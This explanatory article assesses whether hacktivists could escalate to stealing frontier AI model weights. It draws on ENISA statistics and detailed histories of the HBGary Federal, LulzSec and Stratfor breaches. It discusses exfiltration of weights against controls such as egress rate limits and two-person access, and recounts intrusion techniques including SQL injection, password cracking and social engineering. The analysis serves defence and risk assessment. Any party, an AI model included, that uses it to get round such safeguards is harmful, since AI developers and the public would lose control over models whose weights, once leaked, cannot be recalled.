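# Whether hacktivists can escalate from disruption to data and model theft

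## The difference between disruption, intrusion and theft

A hacktivist is a person or group that attacks computer systems mainly to advance a political or moral cause. According to *From Ideology to Financial Gain* (2025), a study by the security company Rapid7 of three groups that moved into crime, hacktivists have historically protested through website defacements, data leaks and denial-of-service attacks. A defacement replaces the page that visitors see. A denial-of-service attack floods a service with traffic so that real users cannot reach it. The traffic usually comes from many machines at once, which makes the attack a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Defacement and denial of service are both forms of disruption, because they alter a service's public pages or make it unavailable without taking data. A leak is harder, because somebody has to obtain private data first, often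 by breaking in.

That difference is relevant to a newer worry that hacktivists might steal a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Several leading AI companies keep the files that make up their best models private. A group that opposes those companies, or thinks everyone should have the technology, would have a political reason to steal and publish the files. Most hacktivists have done nothing that would prepare them for this. Since 2011, however, a few groups have broken into organisations' systems, kept their access and published what they took. Any estimate of the risk to AI companies has to start from how those groups worked.

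### What most hacktivists do

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives the most detailed recent figures. It analysed 4,875 incidents affecting the EU between July 2024 and June 2025, and hacktivists accounted for 79% of them. Of the hacktivist incidents, 91.5% (roughly 3,500) were denial-of-service attacks on websites, 5.1% (about 200) were claimed intrusions and 3.4% (about 130) were data breaches. An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's internal systems.

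Few of the floods had any confirmed effect. Boutemeur and colleagues found that, among the five most active groups, even the two most disruptive, Keymous+ and Mr Hamza, slowed or interrupted a website in about 1.5% of their attacks. The busiest group, the pro-Russian NoName057(16), crowd-sources its attacks through a platform called DDoSia and caused almost no confirmed outages. If every group had matched the 1.5% rate, the year's floods would have caused about 50 confirmed disruptions across the EU. The true number may be higher, since victims do not always announce an outage. Still, these results support ENISA's suspicion that NoName057(16) is partly running an information operation, in which announcing an attack matters at least as much as the attack itself.

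The next edition covers calendar year 2025. ENISA (2026) put denial-of-service attacks at 51.3% of recorded incidents, unauthorised access at 39.5% and ideology-driven activity at 57.3%. The lower percentage for ideology-driven activity is poor evidence that hacktivists did less, because it mainly reflects a rise in the number of other incidents counted. *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the dataset had grown to 8,257 incidents. Of these, 57.3% is about 4,700, compared with some 3,850 hacktivist incidents in the earlier edition. The comparison is inexact because the two periods overlap by six months and "ideology-driven" may not exactly match the earlier category.

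Both editions rely mainly on open sources, which skews them towards attacks that somebody announces. Hacktivists usually claim a flood at once, whereas Boutemeur and colleagues estimate that espionage campaigns take between six months and more than four years to come to light. A hacktivist group still undetected inside a network would therefore be missing from the figures. Overcounting is also likely, because the 5.1% consists of intrusions that groups *claimed*. ENISA notes elsewhere in the same volume that hacktivists appear only marginally among recorded intrusions, which is hard to reconcile with 200 genuine break-ins. Neither error is likely to be large enough to change the overall finding that hacktivists mostly carry out floods and rarely steal data.

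### The stages of a theft

An attacker can flood a website without breaking into it. They need its public address and enough traffic, which volunteers or a rented service can supply. They have no reason to hide the attack, since they want people to notice it, and the effect ends soon after the traffic does. A thief has to get through five stages, each of which requires something that flooding does not.

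An intruder first has to get into a system. Across all kinds of attackers, Boutemeur and colleagues traced about 60% of cases to phishing, meaning messages, calls or adverts that trick people into giving up a password or running a malicious program. Attackers exploited software flaws in another 21.3%, and insiders, people who misuse their own legitimate access or lend it to others, accounted for 0.8%. So an intruder needs a mistake by a particular person or a weakness in a particular machine. Flooding a target with traffic requires neither. This is less of a barrier than it sounds, because criminals rent out phishing kits that let low-skilled operators imitate well-known brands, and attackers scan for vulnerable systems within hours of a flaw becoming public. Many intruders can therefore do without a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

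The first account or server that intruders get into rarely holds what they want, so they look for accounts with more authority and move from machine to machine. The attack techniques in ENISA's data are concentrated in this stage, when intruders take stock of nearby systems, files and shared folders and often set up more than one way back in. The work requires patience and knowledge of how companies build their networks, because each step can leave traces for a defender to find. Early discovery can end the whole operation, so it is a greater risk for an intruder than for someone flooding a site with traffic. An intruder who keeps widening their access for weeks or longer without being removed has achieved a sustained intrusion.

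Some intrusions involve no theft. The Z-Pentest Alliance, which ENISA describes as the leading hacktivist threat to critical infrastructure, claims to have reached the control panels of energy and water facilities in several EU countries, and has posted videos of its members tampering with them. The tampering reportedly had no significant effect on operations. The claimed intrusions were also fairly shallow, since the panels were already accessible from the internet.

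A thief who has wide access still has to find the data. Companies accumulate years of files, often under names that only the staff who wrote them understand, and sometimes in a language the intruder reads badly. Finding the right files depends more on curiosity and some understanding of the victim's business than on exceptional technical skill. The thief then has to exfiltrate the data, which means copying it to a place they control. A larger copy takes longer, needs more storage at the other end and produces more unusual outbound traffic.

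Ordinary criminals can sell stolen data or keep it private and demand payment, while hacktivists more often want the public to read it. In ENISA's 2025 dataset, 68.6% of recorded intrusions led to data breaches that sellers advertised on criminal forums. Stealing private data in order to publish it for political effect is called hack-and-leak. It requires a host that will keep the files online, and usually someone who can sort them well enough for journalists to use. Hacktivists can also lose the accounts they publish through. The messaging service Telegram banned or took down more than 60 hacktivist-linked accounts in the first quarter of 2025. Once files are published, outsiders can examine them and test whether the theft was real.

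### Why model weights are an unusual target

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They set the strengths of the connections in the model's network, which a computer adjusts until the network performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without going through its developer. The research organisation RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because a thief who copies them gets the product of the company's spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

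A flooded website comes back once the traffic stops or the owner filters it out, but a published copy of a file may never go away. The consequences last longer with model weights than with most data. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, for example, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can recall weights once they are available for public download. Hosting sites can delete their own copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find the file elsewhere or keep it on a private disk. The developer cannot patch those copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests.

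A stolen model keeps working, but its advantage over a free one may shrink within months, which reduces the damage from the theft. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights themselves. They also report no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

The most obvious difference between model weights and the data hacktivists usually take is size. Waqas (2026), in *Summit Public Schools Breach Exposes 115 GB of Student and Staff Data*, reports that a hacker leaked 115 gigabytes of records from Summit Public Schools in the United States. This was a large leak of ordinary records, including about 21,000 email addresses. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, written when Anthropic had about 300 employees, describes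 the weights of Anthropic's Claude model as a "terabyte-sized" file, which would be nearly nine times as big as the Summit leak.

A terabyte fits on a cheap portable drive, so size alone does not protect data. Size does help when a company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the company's preliminary controls of this kind. A hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second would let the school records out in about 32 hours, but a terabyte would take more than eleven days, long enough for somebody to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also counts the size of weights as an advantage for the defender. It adds that the attacker benefits because users expect to send a model an enormous number of requests every day, so the systems that hold the weights cannot simply be disconnected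 from outside networks.

Far fewer people need access to weights than to email or customer records. Nearly every employee has a mailbox, and support staff may open customer files all day, so an intruder who compromises almost anyone's account gains something worth leaking. Weights can be kept on a few secured servers. A later RAND report contrasts them with a company's research insights, which spread through code, documents and conversation. RAND also advises AI companies to let fewer people access weights, and Anthropic requires two people to authorise access. A single stolen password has been enough to start many data thefts, but it should not be enough to reach weights protected by a two-person rule.

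### Judging what happened

Hacktivists have good reasons to exaggerate, since they want attention and a false claim carries little risk if the victim stays silent. Boutemeur and colleagues doubt the Z-Pentest Alliance's advertised connection with Sandworm, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Groups can also present old data as a new breach. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026) reports that, after arrests disrupted the criminal group ShinyHunters, impostors took its name and relisted old breaches. One of them advertised 335.9 million records that it attributed to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The security firm Cyble judged the impostors' claims "improbable". The impostors were criminals, but a hacktivist group can use the same trick, and a reader who sees only the announcement can't easily detect it.

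Even the label "hacktivist" needs care, since Sandworm has run a group that posed as hacktivists and CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the EU institutions' own response team, writes of "supposed hacktivists". Six questions help to establish how far a group really got, and they apply to every case from 2011 onwards:

1. How did they get in? A guessed password and a zero-day both open the door, but only the zero-day points to rare skill or money.
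2. How long did they stay? A group that remained for weeks had to avoid discovery while it worked, which is much closer to what a theft of weights would probably require than a raid lasting an afternoon.
3. What did they take? The kind of data matters as much as the quantity, because a mail archive that the whole staff uses is easier to reach than a file behind special controls.
4. Who helped? An insider, a criminal partner or a state can supply what the group lacks, and the same theft then says less about what hacktivists can do alone. Help can also move an operation up RAND's five-class scale of attackers, which runs from an amateur to a leading state's top-priority effort.
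5. Whose word does the account rest on? Court records, a victim's admission and files that outsiders have checked all deserve more trust than the group's own post. An attacker's detailed confession may be accurate, but it is also publicity.
6. How did it end? A group that stopped by choice may have been able to go further, while arrests show where its secrecy failed. A prosecution can also bring out details that neither the attackers nor the victim wanted to publish.

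## The HBGary Federal breach of February 2011

In February 2011 a few members of Anonymous broke into HBGary Federal, a small American security contractor, and published its executives' email. Anonymous was a collective with no formal membership that usually used denial-of-service attacks. In December 2010 its supporters had flooded the websites of MasterCard, PayPal and Visa after the companies cut off donations to WikiLeaks, a publisher of leaked documents. The HBGary Federal breach went well beyond disrupting websites, because the attackers stole data. It is unusually well documented, with evidence from prosecutors, the victim and the stolen emails.

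### Barr's claim and the response

Greg Hoglund, who ran the security firm HBGary, Inc., set up HBGary Federal in 2009 as a sister company to sell services to the US government. He recruited Aaron Barr, a former navy intelligence officer, to lead it. A year later the company had three employees and hardly any contracts. *Anonymous strikes back* (Olson, 2012) reports that Barr hoped to win business with a conference talk unmasking the leaders of Anonymous. He joined its chat rooms under a false name and noted when regular participants left. If a known supporter then became active on Facebook, Barr assumed that this was the person who had left the chat. With so many people in the chat rooms, this method was bound to produce false matches.

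The *Financial Times* published Barr's claims on Friday 4 February. He told the newspaper that only about 30 people in Anonymous were continuously active and that ten of them managed most decisions, according to eWeek's *Anonymous Attacks HBGary Federal, Steals Corporate E-mail*. He also agreed to meet the FBI the following Monday. He and Hoglund expected Anonymous to retaliate, but Barr thought the worst it could do was knock the company's website offline for a couple of days.

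That afternoon four hackers who called themselves Sabu, Kayla, Topiary and Tflow met in a private chat room. Some of them had never spoken before. According to Olson, they were reading Barr's email that same night, and by Saturday seven people were going through it. They found his research and saw that it did not mention Sabu, Kayla or Topiary. They spent the weekend copying mail and took over the company's website on Sunday evening, during the Super Bowl, about two days after they began.

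### Five weak points

The group began with HBGary Federal's public website, which ran on publishing software from an outside developer. The software was open to SQL injection, an attack in which a website's database treats text submitted by a visitor as a command. Sabu found the flaw by scanning the site, and the group used it to retrieve a list of staff usernames and passwords. In *HBGary hack*, a review of the lessons for other companies, Zdrnja (2011) called the flaw really simple and noted that injection flaws topped a standard industry list of web weaknesses in 2010. Regular testing would probably have caught the flaw.

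The database stored the passwords as hashes, the outputs of a formula that scrambles a password and is impractical to reverse. An attacker therefore has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. HBGary Federal's site used MD5, a formula designed for speed, and Zdrnja noted that graphics processors could already test hundreds of millions of guesses a second. Barr's password had six lowercase letters and two digits. At 300 million guesses a second, a computer could try every eight-character combination of lowercase letters and digits in under three hours. Four more random characters would have raised the time to about 500 years.

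Olson reports that the hackers could not crack three executives' password hashes. Sabu then posted the hashes on a public forum, where volunteers cracked all three within a couple of hours. Longer passwords would have been the simplest defence. A slower hashing formula would also have helped, as would a "salt", random text added to each password before hashing so that attackers cannot look up the hash in a ready-made table.

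Barr had used his website password for his work email, Twitter, Facebook and several other accounts. If each had had a separate password, the intruders could only have changed some web pages. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have kept them out of the email even with the right password. Hoglund told the journalist Robert Lemos that Google, the company's email provider, had recently made this available and that HBGary hadn't switched it on. He said in Information Age's *Has Anonymous attack been the making of HBGary?* that he had been a week away from doing so.

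Hoglund has given two accounts of how the hackers got Barr's password. On the night of the attack, he told Krebs on Security (2011) that they got Barr's credentials through HBGary Federal's insecure web server. A year later, he told the magazine CIO that they had stolen the password from an online poker game's server. The first account agrees with Olson's and is more likely to be right. In both accounts, the password worked on the email system only because Barr had reused it.

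Barr was also an administrator of the email service that the two companies shared, so the group could use his account to reset other people's passwords. In SC Magazine's *Anonymous takes over security firm in vengeful hack*, Hoglund said his own mailbox had a "ridiculously long password", but this didn't protect it because the group could reset it. He later recommended having a single administrator account that works from only one location. Under that rule, the loss of Barr's everyday account would have exposed mainly his own mail.

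The company was also slow to cut the intruders off. Hoglund spent close to an hour on the phone persuading Google of his identity while the group kept downloading. Google wanted him to prove it by placing a file on HBGary's website, which the company had just taken down.

The hackers controlled Hoglund's mailbox, and one of them used it to email an administrator of rootkit.com, a forum Hoglund ran about software for hiding an intruder's presence on a computer. The hacker pretended to be Hoglund, abroad and in a rush, and asked for remote access and a new password. The administrator agreed, and kept helping even when "Hoglund" had to ask what his own username was. Zdrnja advises confirming such requests through a second channel, and in this case a phone call to Hoglund would have been enough.

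Olson attributes these messages to Sabu, but a grand jury in the Southern District of New York attributed them to Ryan Ackroyd, who used the name Kayla, in its indictment in *United States of America v. Ryan Ackroyd* (2012). According to Olson, Sabu gave Kayla the credit because she claimed to be a 16-year-old girl, which would embarrass HBGary more. The deception did not produce the company's emails, although Zdrnja's review implied that it had. A reader pointed out to him that rootkit.com was a separate site and that the mail came from the email service.

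### What the group took and published

Published counts of the stolen emails range from 40,000 to more than 70,000. Softpedia's *Anonymous Releases More HBGary Emails and Makes Them Searchable* and the news site The Hacker News make it possible to count the mailboxes separately, which resolves much of the disagreement.

| Mailbox | Emails | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Barr | 16,906 | First |
| Phil Wallisch, HBGary consultant | 15,156 | First |
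| Ted Vera, HBGary Federal's chief operating officer | 12,134 | First |
| Greg Hoglund | 27,606 | Second, about a week later |
| Total | 71,802 | |

The first release therefore contained 44,196 emails, which fits Olson's figure of more than 40,000. The often repeated figure of 50,000 comes from a press release that Anonymous issued the next day. The grand jury's figure of approximately 60,000 and the "over 60,000" in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *HBGary Federal* match neither the first release nor the total, and may be early estimates. The total of 71,802 is the best supported figure and also appears in IT Pro's *Anonymous empire strikes back against HBGary*.

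The hackers initially held back Hoglund's emails because Penny Leavy, HBGary's president and Hoglund's wife, had pleaded with them in a public chat room. They released the emails after the company announced that it was working with the police and suggested that some of the emails already published were fake. Anonymous replied that most of them carried digital signatures, which outsiders can use to check whether anyone has altered a message. The searchable archive was a little over nine gigabytes, about 1% of the terabyte that VentureBeat's description implies for Claude's weights.

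The group took usernames and hashed passwords for about 80,000 accounts from rootkit.com. The grand jury alleged that the group's members cracked tens of thousands of the passwords and published them. They also wiped the forum and used Barr's Twitter account to post his home address and Social Security number. A few days later, Sabu told the others that he had deleted data from an HBGary server. IAPP's *HBGary Federal CEO resigns after hack* (2011) put the loss at gigabytes of company research.

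Topiary announced that Anonymous now had Stuxnet, the computer worm that had sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, but the claim meant little. A researcher at the security company Norman replied that the group had only the compiled program and a partial reconstruction of its code, both already public.

### The proposals in the emails

The emails caused a scandal over proposals to help Bank of America, which had little to do with Anonymous. CJR's *The HBGary Federal Scandal* (2011) describes how the law firm Hunton & Williams had asked three contractors, HBGary Federal, Palantir Technologies and Berico Technologies, for ideas to help the bank, which expected WikiLeaks to publish its internal documents. The contractors' presentation, as quoted in emptywheel's *The Disinformation Campaign Bank of America Considered*, suggested spreading disinformation and sending WikiLeaks fake documents, then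 exposing the error. According to Olson, it also proposed cyberattacks on the WikiLeaks website.

Barr also wanted to target WikiLeaks supporters. In an email quoted by Type Investigations (2013), he singled out the journalist Glenn Greenwald and argued that such professionals, if pushed, "will choose professional preservation over cause". He also suggested tracking and intimidating people who had donated to WikiLeaks. Parallel proposals targeted critics of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. One was to plant a false document with a union-backed group and then discredit the group for using it.

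These were sales pitches, and the emails do not show that anyone carried them out. Bank of America and the Chamber both denied involvement. ABA Journal's *E-Mails Suggest Law Firm Considered ‘Dirty-Tricks’ Plan to Discredit Chamber Critics* quotes an email about a demonstration that had "sold the Chamber", but contractors hoping for a fee had reason to overstate a client's interest. Palantir and Berico cut their ties with HBGary Federal and, as Common Dreams (2011) complained, tried to leave it with all the blame. CJR cited emails showing that Palantir had quickly accepted Barr's suggestion about Greenwald. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, apologised to Greenwald (Techdirt, 2011), which is also good evidence that the emails were genuine.

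The hackers knew nothing about these proposals when they broke in. Olson attributes the attack to revenge and a wish to bully someone who seemed to deserve it. The political justification came later, from people who read the archive. A group that copies everything can do political damage without knowing what it has taken, if outsiders are willing to search it.

### Consequences for the company

HBGary disconnected its systems from the internet during the investigation. It also pulled out of the RSA Conference, a major security trade show, citing threats of violence. Barr resigned about three weeks after the breach. According to SC Magazine's *ManTech acquires HBGary for its anti-malware products*, HBGary Federal no longer existed by the time the contractor ManTech bought HBGary, Inc. in 2012.

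Hoglund had predicted losses in the millions of dollars, but revenue at HBGary, the parent company, was 85% higher in the third quarter of 2011 than a year earlier. He thought customers sympathised because they saw themselves as possible targets. Later that year, Barr was head of cybersecurity at a large federal contractor, according to POGO's *The Return of Aaron Barr*. The hackers used their new fame to launch another group, LulzSec, and several later faced charges. Sabu (Hector Monsegur) pleaded guilty to crimes that included the HBGary hacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Hackers in the United States and Abroad Charged* (2012).

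### How much skill it took

On the night of the attack, Krebs reported Hoglund's view that the intruders "showed real skills". Hoglund noted that they had started on an unimportant system, worked towards valuable ones and talked an administrator into giving them control. A month later he told Lemos that there had been no real hack, only a stolen password. Both accounts suited him, because a security company looks less careless if its attackers were skilled, and a stolen password implied that its own network had not been breached. The IAPP report was more critical, describing unpatched servers, simple passwords used on several systems and "standard, widely known techniques".

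The evidence mostly supports the harsher view of HBGary's defences. The website flaw may have been new to the software's developer, and so technically a zero-day, but it was a very common type and Sabu found it in an afternoon. The group spent no money and got free help with the passwords. It also did not have to stay hidden for long. On Saturday Barr noticed extra traffic to the website but did not suspect that anyone was in his email. He thought a flood attack was starting and asked a contact in Anonymous to call it off.

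Still, the hackers deserve some credit for working out within hours what each new account would let them do. They also divided the work well, though they barely knew each other. Sabu and Kayla did most of the hacking, Tflow packaged the emails, and Topiary handled publicity. Zdrnja was unimpressed by the website attack but admired how the hackers deceived the rootkit.com administrator.

It is less clear how far the group got into HBGary, Inc. itself. Hoglund later insisted that the group never came near the company's internal network. But he had earlier told Krebs that the hackers broke into a technical support server, and the grand jury alleged unauthorised access to servers in California and Colorado. The hackers probably reached some of the company's machines, but their documented haul was email and forum accounts.

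The trick on the administrator would be the hardest step for an AI company to prevent, because it relied on a colleague's willingness to help. But a two-person rule would have forced the hackers to fool a second person.

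## LulzSec and AntiSec, from the summer of 2011 to Stratfor

The hackers who broke into HBGary Federal belonged to a loose group called Internet Feds, which also stole the broadcaster Fox's data on more than 70,000 potential talent show contestants. In May 2011 Sabu, Kayla, Topiary and Tflow joined two others, Pwnsauce and AVUnit, to form Lulz Security, or LulzSec ("lulz" is internet slang for laughs). They divided the work much as they had at HBGary. Tflow also told the others what to do next and AVUnit supplied servers, according to *Government's Notice of Intent to Move Pursuant to Section 5K1.1(A)(1)-(5)* (2014), a court filing about Sabu's sentence by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

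Sabu, a New Yorker named Hector Monsegur, told investigators that he began hacking in 1999 and had broken into thousands of computers by early 2004. He later stole credit card numbers, sold some and used others to pay his own bills.

FBI agents came to Sabu's home on 7 June 2011, weeks after LulzSec began. He confessed, agreed to cooperate and was back online under the same name within hours. From then on, the FBI had an informant in the group's chat rooms.

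### How the group found its targets

Prosecutors wrote that Monsegur and his partners "indiscriminately targeted" governments, companies and news organisations. Their victims included Nintendo, the US Senate's website and the games company Bethesda Softworks. But the group chose some targets for a reason. It attacked the public broadcaster PBS in retaliation for an episode of the news programme *Frontline*, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

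Help Net Security's *Sony Pictures LulzSec hacker sentenced* reports that Cody Kretsinger, a LulzSec member, admitted that he and others had probed Sony Pictures' systems for weaknesses. That suggests they picked the company first and then took whatever they could reach. They got in through a SQL injection flaw, the same common type that had exposed HBGary Federal's website.

In its announcement, reproduced in *YASH Yet Another Sony Hack* (2011), LulzSec boasted that this one flaw gave access to everything, including more than a million unencrypted passwords. It also admitted that it had copied only samples, because taking the rest would have required several more weeks and resources it lacked. The group chose to announce the breach immediately rather than spend longer on a more complete theft. Sony put the number of affected accounts at 37,500, as Olivarez-Giles (2011) reported in *Sony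 denies LulzSec hacked 1 million user accounts, estimates it was 37,500*, while the Department of Justice later put it at about 100,000 users. The million was therefore LulzSec's estimate of what it could have taken, though Help Net Security repeated it as the number of accounts compromised.

Jeremy Hammond, an activist from Chicago, had already broken into the Arizona Department of Public Safety, the state's police agency, when he went to LulzSec for help with publicity. He had served a two-year sentence for hacking a conservative website, and his supervised release had ended only weeks earlier. He offered LulzSec training manuals, private emails and other files, according to the *Government's Memorandum of Law with Respect to Sentencing* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2013).

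LulzSec published the first batch on 23 June under a Spanish title insulting the border police. It included officers' home addresses and phone numbers and details about their spouses. The department had to shut down its external email server and its fingerprint identification system, and a retired officer and his wife received hundreds of harassing calls. Topiary later told the BBC that the hack had gone too far.

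In his statement at sentencing, published in Sparrow Media's *Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison, Jeremy Hammond Uses Allocution*, Hammond said that he targeted law enforcement because of racism and inequality in how it applied the law. In the summer of 2011, several LulzSec members joined others to form Operation Anti-Security, or AntiSec, which also targeted law enforcement. AntiSec claimed to have broken into systems used by more than 50 American police departments. Some police websites shared a supplier, which makes that number less impressive. *Jeremy Hammond Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, lists Brooks-Jeffrey Marketing, an Arkansas company that maintained such sites, among the victims he admitted hacking.

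The group's fame also helped it gain access without hacking. Prosecutors alleged that a journalist gave Internet Feds his login for the Tribune Company, a media business, because he hoped to be invited to the group's private chats. Monsegur tried the login and found that it gave access to the company's entire system.

The hackers often had a political or personal motive, but their choice of victim depended heavily on who was vulnerable. If one police website was secure, they could try another. A thief who wanted the weights of a particular AI model would have far fewer alternatives, and exploiting a flaw in the developer's public website would be only a first step toward reaching them.

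### Inside Stratfor

Strategic Forecasting, or Stratfor, was a private intelligence firm in Austin, Texas, that sold analysis to companies, individuals and government agencies. A hacker from outside AntiSec, called hyrriiya, found the first way in. *Email from "hyrriiya"* (2014), a message sent to Hammond's lawyers in May 2012 that became a court exhibit, gives the hacker's account. A Stratfor article about Anonymous had convinced hyrriiya that the firm had informants in the movement. Around 7 November 2011, hyrriiya found "by sheer accident" that two Stratfor databases gave administrative access without a password.

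In the email, hyrriiya dates the first contact with AntiSec to mid-November. However, chat logs described in The Daily Dot's *How an FBI informant orchestrated the Stratfor hack* show hyrriiya telling Monsegur about the break-in on 4 December. The logs are better evidence of when contact began, since hyrriiya had kept no records and wrote the email from memory. They do not establish when the break-in began.

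Monsegur told Hammond about Stratfor on 5 December and soon brought hyrriiya into AntiSec's private chat room. About 20 minutes after the introduction, Hammond concluded that hyrriiya needed help to get into the company's servers. At the time, hyrriiya told Hammond that they had only one database, but later claimed to have had access to all of Stratfor's systems.

Hammond took nine days to get from that database to full control. On 14 December he told a colleague that he had worked another eight hours after the others left and now had complete access. He could also read employees' email, and mentioned that staff had complained about a few minutes of downtime. Five days later he put off checking whether a copy had finished because it was business hours at Stratfor. He was clearly trying to avoid notice, which LulzSec had seldom needed to do for long.

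The group defaced the website and wiped the servers on 24 December, after ten days of full control. Hammond had known of the opening for 19 days. If hyrriiya's date is right, outsiders had some access for almost seven weeks.

The Stratfor breach is weaker evidence that the hackers could stay hidden. The FBI told Stratfor about the breach in early December, so the company knew about the intruders for most of this period. Its chairman, George Friedman, later said the FBI had asked it not to tell subscribers. That request explains why the company stayed silent, but not why Hammond could still take over more servers.

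### What the group took and destroyed

Prosecutors put the theft at 200 gigabytes or more, about 22 times the size of the searchable HBGary archive. The stolen data included employees' emails, internal documents, records of about 860,000 clients and about 60,000 payment card numbers. AntiSec claimed to have 75,000 cards. FBI agent Milan Patel examined the published files and found details for nearly 60,000, according to *Sealed Complaint*, the document that supported Hammond's arrest.

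Stratfor had stored card numbers and security codes unencrypted, which made the theft more damaging. Like HBGary Federal, it hashed passwords with MD5. In January, Monsegur referred to a list with 92% of the hashes cracked.

The emails were harder to handle than the cards. On 19 December one of Hammond's partners described a file of about 200 gigabytes, which Hammond took to be the mail. The partner did not know how they would cope with it, and Hammond later said they needed several servers to receive the emails. If the group moved 200 gigabytes during its ten days of full control, it averaged 20 gigabytes a day. At that rate a terabyte, the reported size of Claude's weights, would have taken 50 days. The transfer may have been faster, because nobody gave exact start and finish times, but storing even a fifth of a terabyte was a practical problem for these hackers.

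They also had to make the archive readable. One member wrote a script to sort the messages, and on 26 December Hammond was still trying to repair a faulty file. He thought few people would download the whole archive and wanted a website where people could browse it. The emails went to WikiLeaks, which published about five million of them as the Global Intelligence Files. WikiLeaks was still releasing material when a judge sentenced Hammond in November 2013, and Paul Rosenzweig, a security consultant writing for Lawfare, noted a batch of 500,000 new documents that week.

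Hammond wanted to ruin Stratfor as well as expose it. In a chat, he hoped for "bankrupcy, collapse", and the group deleted employees' stored email and the firm's archive of past analysis. The website stayed offline for about six weeks. Prosecutors exaggerated when they said the deletion effectively destroyed the company. Stratfor survived and settled a lawsuit with its customers in June 2012. The Daily Dot obtained an internal memo that put the total cost at roughly $3.78 million.

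People also made at least $700,000 in unauthorised charges to the stolen cards, including donations to charities. Prosecutors had no evidence that Hammond used the cards himself or wanted personal profit, but he encouraged others to use them. He also suggested using the cards to rent servers for publishing the stolen data.

### The FBI's server and the dispute over its role

Both sides agree that the FBI supplied a server that held stolen Stratfor data. Patel wrote that Monsegur, at the FBI's direction, offered the group a server in New York. The group moved card data and emails onto it, and investigators later found a key to it on Hammond's hard drive. Hammond called the server a first base of operations until they could move the data elsewhere. Patel believed they also used several other servers, so the FBI never held the only copy.

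Prosecutors presented the server as a way to limit the damage, because it let the FBI identify stolen cards, warn the card companies and gather evidence against the hackers. Prosecutors also said the FBI had told Stratfor about the breach immediately and kept it informed. In their view, Monsegur was collecting information, while Hammond turned a limited breach into a disaster.

Hammond argued that Monsegur had taken part in every step of the attack while the FBI watched. He also said he had never heard of Stratfor until Monsegur mentioned it, and prosecutors accepted in their 2013 memo that he had learned of it from the informant. The FBI's version, as The Daily Dot summarised it from the *New York Times*, was that Hammond had told Monsegur about the weakness and that it was already too late when agents found out.

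The Daily Dot argued that Monsegur "instigated and orchestrated" the attack with the FBI's full knowledge. The logs show him asking hyrriiya for access, promising Hammond control of a big intelligence company and sending Hammond stolen card details as proof. But The Daily Dot acknowledged it was unclear whether agents had told Monsegur to coordinate the hack. Michael German, a former FBI agent then working for the American Civil Liberties Union, said it was improper to use informants to instigate crimes with innocent victims. Hanni Fakhoury, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said entrapment would depend on whether the FBI had tricked Hammond into the hack, and The Daily Dot thought it had not.

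The FBI's informant, Monsegur, encouraged the attack, and the bureau failed to stop it despite nearly three weeks' notice. There is no good evidence that an agent ordered it. Hammond needed little persuasion, since he had stolen police files before and told Monsegur that he wanted to sink his teeth into the target. Without Monsegur, the card data might well have leaked anyway, because hyrriiya already had it and wanted it public. The theft of the emails depended more on Monsegur introducing hyrriiya to Hammond, because hyrriiya had not reached the mail server.

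Hammond made a similar complaint about later attacks. He said that Monsegur gave him lists of vulnerable foreign government websites and that the FBI might have used the access he obtained. Prosecutors called the allegation baseless and said that the FBI had warned the affected governments after his arrest.

### Arrests and sentences

FBI agents arrested Hammond in Chicago on 5 March 2012, and the Department of Justice announced charges against the others the next day. It also revealed that Monsegur had pleaded guilty the previous August. The U.S. Attorney's Office said his help contributed to the prosecution of eight people.

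| Person | Part in the group | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Hammond | AntiSec; Arizona and Stratfor | 10 years in prison |
| Ryan Cleary | LulzSec associate | 32 months in prison |
| Ryan Ackroyd (Kayla) | LulzSec core | 30 months in prison |
| Jake Davis (Topiary) | LulzSec core | 24 months in a young offender institution |
| Mustafa Al-Bassam (Tflow) | LulzSec core | 20 months, suspended, and community service |
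| Darren Martyn (Pwnsauce) | LulzSec core | Probation and a fine |
| Donncha O'Cearrbhail (Palladium) | LulzSec associate | Probation and a fine |
| Cody Kretsinger (Recursion) | Sony Pictures | A year and a day in prison |
| Hector Monsegur (Sabu) | LulzSec core; informant | Time served (seven months) |

Kretsinger also had to pay $605,663 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California. Raynaldo Rivera, who went to prison for the same attack, had to pay the same amount, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

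Hammond's sentence was the longest partly because he had a previous hacking conviction. It was the legal maximum for the charge he admitted. Monsegur's sentencing guidelines range was 21 to 26 years, but prosecutors asked for leniency. *Leading Member Of The International Cybercriminal Group "Lulzsec" Sentenced*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, quotes the judge calling his cooperation "truly extraordinary". Monsegur had spent his seven months in custody for making unauthorised posts online while on bail.

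Prosecutors credited him with helping the FBI prevent or limit at least 300 other hacks. They gave this figure while arguing for a lighter sentence, so they had no reason to be conservative. He also helped check other hackers' claims. When Anonymous claimed to have hacked the American electrical grid, members told him it was a hoax.

### Why the group lasted only months

LulzSec's members planned to destroy evidence and disband if one of them was arrested or stayed silent for too long. The plan failed because Monsegur came back online so quickly, and his partners had no way of knowing that he had changed sides. A captured member who faces decades in prison has a strong reason to cooperate, and LulzSec gave each member plenty of information to trade.

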